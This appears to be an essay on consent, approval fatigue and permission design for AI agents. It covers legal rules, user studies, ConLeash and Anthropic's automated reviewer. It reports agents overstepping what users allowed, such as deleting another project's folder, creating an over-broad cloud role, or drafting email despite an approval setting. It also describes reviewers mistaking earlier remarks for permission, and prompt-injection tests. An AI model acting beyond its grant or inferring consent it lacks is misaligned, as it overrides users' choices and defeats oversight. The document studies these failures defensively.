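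Consent makes it morally permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, such as copying their private files. It seems to do this only if the person has at least roughly understood what they are agreeing to. Someone who knowingly skips the reading has accepted a risk, and it is fair to hold them to the ordinary results. Someone whose attention has lapsed without their noticing has not chosen to take that risk, although the log shows the same button press in both cases.

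In contract law, a signature usually binds the person who signed, whether or not they read the document. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order form for a cigarette machine. She had not read it, but she had signed it and nobody had misled her. Like apparent authority, the rule protects outsiders who rely on what they can see. A hotel therefore shouldn't lose money on a booking that a traveller approved because the traveller had answered sixty prompts that afternoon.

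Under other rules, how a company obtained consent matters more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the company must prove that it obtained consent. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count. Under the second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove otherwise. None of these rules invalidates consent merely because the person was tired, but they do allow courts to consider how the request was designed as well as whether the person clicked.

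This approach suits the relationship between a grantor and the agent's provider because the provider, unlike the hotel, decides how often to ask and what to display. Once a provider's own experiment has found that people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, it can't credibly cite the next approval as proof that the user reviewed the action. Users might become careless if they could disown any approval by pleading fatigue, but a provider could fairly answer that plea by showing that the request was rare, clearly worded and different from the routine ones.

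An approval that someone gives out of fatigue, without reading the request, can also be mistaken later for permission to take a larger action. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but had mistaken an earlier remark or approval for permission. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls such remarks and approvals "approval-shaped evidence".

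Logs could at least record the exact text on the screen, the number of prompts in the previous hour and the time between the prompt and the click, all of which anyone judging the approval later would need. Someone who approves a 400-line script 0.8 seconds after it appears has not read it. Timing is less useful for a short, familiar command, which an expert can judge at a glance. A slow answer may only mean that the person was away from the screen.

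## Alternatives to asking every time

If people approve most prompts without reading them, the software around an agent has to settle more decisions without a prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems, mostly research proposals, that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tries out five commercial agents. It focuses on individual settings because one rule can't suit everybody. For example, a rule that an agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines would be too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel agency and too loose for somebody who never wants to share them.

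The systems differ in how the user states a permission, how software turns it into a rule, and what stops the agent from breaking that rule. A user might write an ordinary sentence, choose from a menu, or state nothing and let a model predict what they would allow. Fixed code might then enforce the rule, another model might judge each action, or the user might still answer prompts.

Twelve of the 21 systems try to reduce the user's work, eleven write their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, so that the same request always gets the same answer. None fully achieves all three, though Michael and Roesner think a system could. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

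The commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 tended towards one of two extremes, either prompting constantly or letting the model decide with little explanation. With the "Needs approval" setting switched on, Anthropic's Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does no harm, but the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, while its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. Codex had a separate switch for automated review, which was off by default. These products change quickly, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.

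### Rules written in advance

A standing rule, such as "never delete anything", should reduce the number of prompts people get and protect them when they are tired. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The agent attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the tasks required and seven that overreached, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing the trip publicly.

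One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group was asked about only ten, because a model had reviewed all 18 beforehand and allowed the other eight. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

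| | Asked every time | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked every time (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

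The rules failed because most of them still required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules triggered prompts for 199 overreach actions, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Too many prompts can't explain this, since the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people who were asked every time. Their blocking rate was the lowest of the three even counting the 31 actions that "never" rules stopped, so it also doesn't fully explain the result that people who wrote "never" got fewer prompts and left more permissive participants to answer them. The rule writers may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed some kind of check, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

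Stricter rules would have helped only partly. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If all 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of overreach, still less than the people who were asked every time. In the other three categories, "never" would also have stopped useful actions, such as booking the $35 ride to the airport that the user had requested.

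Approving overreach is not always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 rule writers who saw that prompt approved it, as did most people in the other groups, and they may have been glad of the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule writer who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve that action, and in 24 of them the person did.

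Yan worked alone, without access to an ethics board, and the participants had nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, which could have made the groups differ from the start. But among the 94 people originally randomized, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Only 16 of those 94 had written rules, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

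Participants felt in control under all three designs, so testing only whether customers liked the rules would have missed the problem. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions they will be asked about and how often. The software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times but still asking about new ones.

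Someone also has to match a rule like "never delete" to the tools that delete things. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on it failed to block 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The experiment itself used labels that Yan had checked by hand, so a product that relied on such a classifier would probably protect people less well than the experiment suggests.

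### Learning from past answers

*Options, Not Clicks* proposes ConLeash, a program that builds narrow rules from the answers people give anyway. It sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from (i), where it goes (o), how sensitive it is (s) and what effects the call has (E). An earlier approval with the properties i′, o′, s′ and E′ covers a new call if

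i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊑ s′ and E ⊆ E′

Here ⊑ means "no broader than", and E ⊆ E′ means that the new call has no effect that the approval didn't include. Suppose an agent looking for prices asks to search the folder `/project/sales/`, and the user allows reading anywhere in that folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/` goes beyond i′, so ConLeash prompts the user again. It also prompts the user before the agent deletes a file in the sales folder, because deletion is a new effect. An ordinary "Always allow" button for the file tool could have permitted the `/home/` search and the deletion too.

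Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside a conventional approval box. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional box. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of calls, and 15 of the 16 people preferred ConLeash. The study was small, and a preference for fewer interruptions doesn't show that people chose sensible boundaries. ConLeash's advantage is that a careless "always" permits much less than it would in the conventional box.

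The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. They found 291 calls that crossed a boundary the developer had accepted. ConLeash caught 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. In one session, an agent working in project A deleted a folder in project B. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash caught it because the developer had allowed work only in project A.

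This result is weak evidence of which system is safer. The researchers defined crossings by ConLeash's own idea of a boundary, while auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many crossings are not dangerous. Asking about every crossing would also have added about six prompts to each session.

ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so a quick tap during one task can become a standing permission. The researchers warn of "consent erosion", in which permissions gradually grow beyond what the user first intended. ConLeash makes each expansion smaller, but every new prompt is another chance to expand permissions, and a tired user may pick the broadest option.

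A system can try to predict approvals instead of saving them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a tax number with a tax program. To predict these decisions, they combined a language model that read each person's earlier answers with a method that finds people with similar histories, which shopping sites use to recommend products.

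The combined system predicted 85.1% of lasting decisions correctly, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. When it had no history for a person, it used facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy, and its accuracy was 66.9%. Answers to one to four earlier queries raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

As a baseline, a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were to share. That is better than 66.9%, but the program would never have protected anybody's data. How often the predictor shares data against a person's wishes matters more than its overall accuracy. Even with a full history, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had chosen never to share.

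A system that correctly predicts a person's decision can also repeat that person's mistake. Wu and colleagues included requests for data that the task didn't need, and warned participants that this might happen. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A system trained on those answers would be counted as accurate if it made the same mistake.

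Fatigue is also a problem for systems that learn from users' decisions. If somebody approves a request just to clear the screen, the system will repeat that approval without giving them another chance to notice the mistake. Michael and Roesner criticise two such systems for giving users no way to prevent or undo this learning.

A system can probably learn more from refusals than from approvals. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous ones. If those rates applied to the same people, they would be about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an average one. Their approval rates would differ much less, at 86% for dangerous commands and 97% for average ones. A cautious system could therefore prohibit a kind of action after one refusal, but only propose a rule allowing it after repeated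 approvals. The user would then confirm or reject the rule, a rarer and more important decision than the ones it replaced.

### A model that reviews the agent

An automated reviewer checks the five-hundredth request as carefully as the first. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, which Anthropic described in March 2026. Read-only tools run without review, as do edits inside the user's project, because the user can undo them. For most other actions, the reviewer reads what the user has written and what the agent is about to do. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving an action.

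The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it would serve the user's goal. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to create a role with full control of the company's cloud account after a user asked for read-only access to billing records. The role would have included access to those records, but the user hadn't asked for the rest.

The review has two stages. A quick filter that leans towards blocking checks the action first. If the filter flags the action, the model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision. The user doesn't normally see a prompt. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user.

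The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic's employees, while the full process blocked 0.4%. The full process missed about nine of 52 real cases of overreach, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for somebody who carefully reads every request.

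Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces more false alarms than correct ones if overreach is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. The reviewer would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistaken. That many mistaken blocks would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person, but they do little harm if the agent tries another way.

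How a system handles the model's objections may matter as much as their accuracy. In Yan's experiment, the model correctly identified all seven overreach actions but left the decision to participants, who approved 46% of the flagged actions. Anthropic's reviewer blocks actions without asking the user, which avoids this problem but leaves nobody to correct the reviewer when it is wrong. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside service, whatever the user has written. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

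Anthropic updated the reviewer before it became the default in August. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and that changes made in response cut the share of attacks the reviewer missed from 12% to 7%. In another test, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This test could show little about what the reviewer added, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even without it.

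Anthropic reports that in the August comparison of flagged work sessions, 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious unrequested harm, against 6.3% of manual approval sessions, and that auto mode did better at every severity level. But users chose their own mode, and the rates also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm, all of which were flagged. If the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Different flagging rates could also hide a larger advantage for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the figures are compatible with auto mode being safer but don't establish it.

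### Making the habitual answer safe

The alternatives so far try to take decisions away from inattentive people. Another approach is to expect people to act from habit and design the procedure so that the habit does no harm. *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner, 2009) develops this idea for website logins.

Many banks at the time asked customers to register each computer they used. A customer on a new computer had to answer a personal question, such as the name of a favourite teacher. A fake website could ask the same question and pass the answer to the bank. To stay safe, customers had to refuse to answer questions that the real bank had trained them to answer.

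The alternative was to email the customer a single-use link that registered the computer when clicked. To break in, an attacker had to get the customer to do something unfamiliar with the link instead of clicking it. A customer who clicked as usual, without paying attention, would use up the link and defeat the attack.

Karlof and colleagues call such a procedure a conditioned-safe ceremony. They also draw on forcing functions, which come from safety engineering and prevent a person from continuing until they complete a critical step. For example, a microwave oven won't start with its door open.

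To test the email links, Karlof, Tygar and Wagner had to watch people who weren't thinking about security. In the plan described in *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*, participants believed the research was about predicting which films would earn the most money. They logged in from their own computers to make seven predictions, and received $20 plus up to $3 for each accurate one. The money appeared to build up in their accounts, so they had something to lose.

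The next login after the fifth prediction led to a simulated attack. One group saw a page with their usual security questions. The other four groups saw a page that claimed there was a fault in the email system and told them not to click the link. Two of these groups were asked to paste the link into a box, and the other two to forward the email. In each pair, one group's registration emails had warned against the requested action and the other's had not.

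The finished study had 200 participants and found that email registration was significantly more secure than the questions. Its designers anticipated two limits. Participants might have taken the attacker's instructions for the researchers' own, and a real attacker might have thought of a better trick. Email registration also conflicts with other security advice, because people who learn to click links in emails from their bank may also click links in fake ones.

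Coding agents currently train people much as the security questions did. A single press of "Allow" approves any command, whether safe or dangerous. In a conditioned-safe version, that press could only start something the user can undo. It would move files marked for deletion to a recoverable folder, save an email as a draft, or run an unfamiliar script in an isolated copy of the project with no passwords in it. Emptying the folder, sending the draft or applying the script's changes to the real project would require a different action in a different place.

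For the $600 trip, pressing "Allow" would reserve a refundable room. To buy the non-refundable flight, the traveller would have to approve the airline and amount in the bank's own app, where the agent can't press anything. Even if the traveller carelessly pressed "Allow" many times, a hijacked agent could spend only money that the traveller could recover.

The attacker could still ask for the unusual action. The agent might tell the traveller that payments are faulty and that they should urgently approve one in the bank's app. This is close to the trick in the film study. The bank's app should therefore name the payee itself, and ideally reject any payee the grant doesn't cover.

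The unusual action also has to stay rare, because a person who opened the bank's app 30 times a day would soon do that from habit too. This design suits a traveller who buys two tickets much better than an office that pays hundreds of invoices. It also fails for actions with no reversible version, such as letting an agent read a confidential letter.

Villamarín Salo's *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* proposes warnings that interrupt habits instead of using them. The options appear in random order, some after a delay, so that people can't answer by reflex. This fits the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which warnings that changed lost their effect more slowly than unchanging ones. But the design slows every prompt, including the harmless majority, which gives people another reason to switch prompts off.

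### Whether a model's yes is the grantor's consent

When an automated reviewer lets an agent act, a provider may want to treat the result as though the user had agreed. The argument would go like this:

1. A person can authorise somebody or something else to say yes on their behalf.
2. A grantor who uses automated review gives the reviewer that authority.
3. The reviewer approved this action within its authority.
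4. The grantor has therefore consented to the action.

The opening premise is true of people. An employer who lets an office manager approve invoices up to $500 can't complain that nobody asked about one for $90. One objection, as with powers of attorney, is that a model owes no duties and can't pay for its mistakes. The provider could reply that the reviewer is only an instrument, like a standing order at a bank. A customer who sets up a standing order for rent has consented to next month's payment. But that customer chose the landlord and the amount, whereas a reviewer rules on actions that nobody had thought of when the user switched it on. The comparison works for kinds of action that the user could have foreseen, and weakens as the actions become more surprising.

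Whether the grantor gave the reviewer any authority depends on the product. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Users received a notice and can switch back. Those who read the notice and carried on have agreed to automated review, but dismissing it unread is no more an agreement than leaving a pre-ticked box alone on a website. The Claude user who had selected "Needs approval" had the strongest complaint, because that setting appeared to mean the user would be asked.

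The reviewer exceeds its authority when it mistakes an earlier remark or approval for permission, which was the usual cause of the misses that Anthropic examined. A provider could fairly answer that users accept an imperfect reviewer, just as employers accept that office managers make mistakes, but accepting a risk is different from consenting to the harm. Someone who lends a friend a car knows that the friend may scratch it, and can still expect the friend to pay for the repair.

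A more basic objection is that the reviewer's approval never adds consent, even when the reviewer makes no mistake. If the user asked for the action, the request already gave consent, and the reviewer only confirms it. If the user didn't ask, the reviewer can judge that the action is harmless or that the user would probably have agreed, but neither judgment is permission, even if it is correct. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a ladder without asking may be right that the owner wouldn't mind, but the owner still hasn't lent it. On this view, the reviewer's approval may still be useful as a safety check.

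Users may be able to consent to a procedure instead of approving each action. A traveller who tells an agent "use your judgement about the hotel, and let the reviewer stop anything risky" seems to have agreed in advance to any reasonable hotel that results. But the consent comes from the traveller's instruction and extends only as far as its wording, so the reviewer can't extend it to a rental car.

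Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It makes both the agent and the reviewer, and it promotes auto mode partly because users on its business plans who adopt it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. A company could reduce this conflict by having its own software, or its bank's, review the most important actions.

This should not affect a hotel that relied on a valid token, but it matters in a dispute between the traveller and the agent's provider. A log entry that reads "approved by user" would be false if only the reviewer had examined the booking. The entry should record the reviewer, its version and the user's instruction that it treated as permission, so that someone can check whether the instruction covered the booking.
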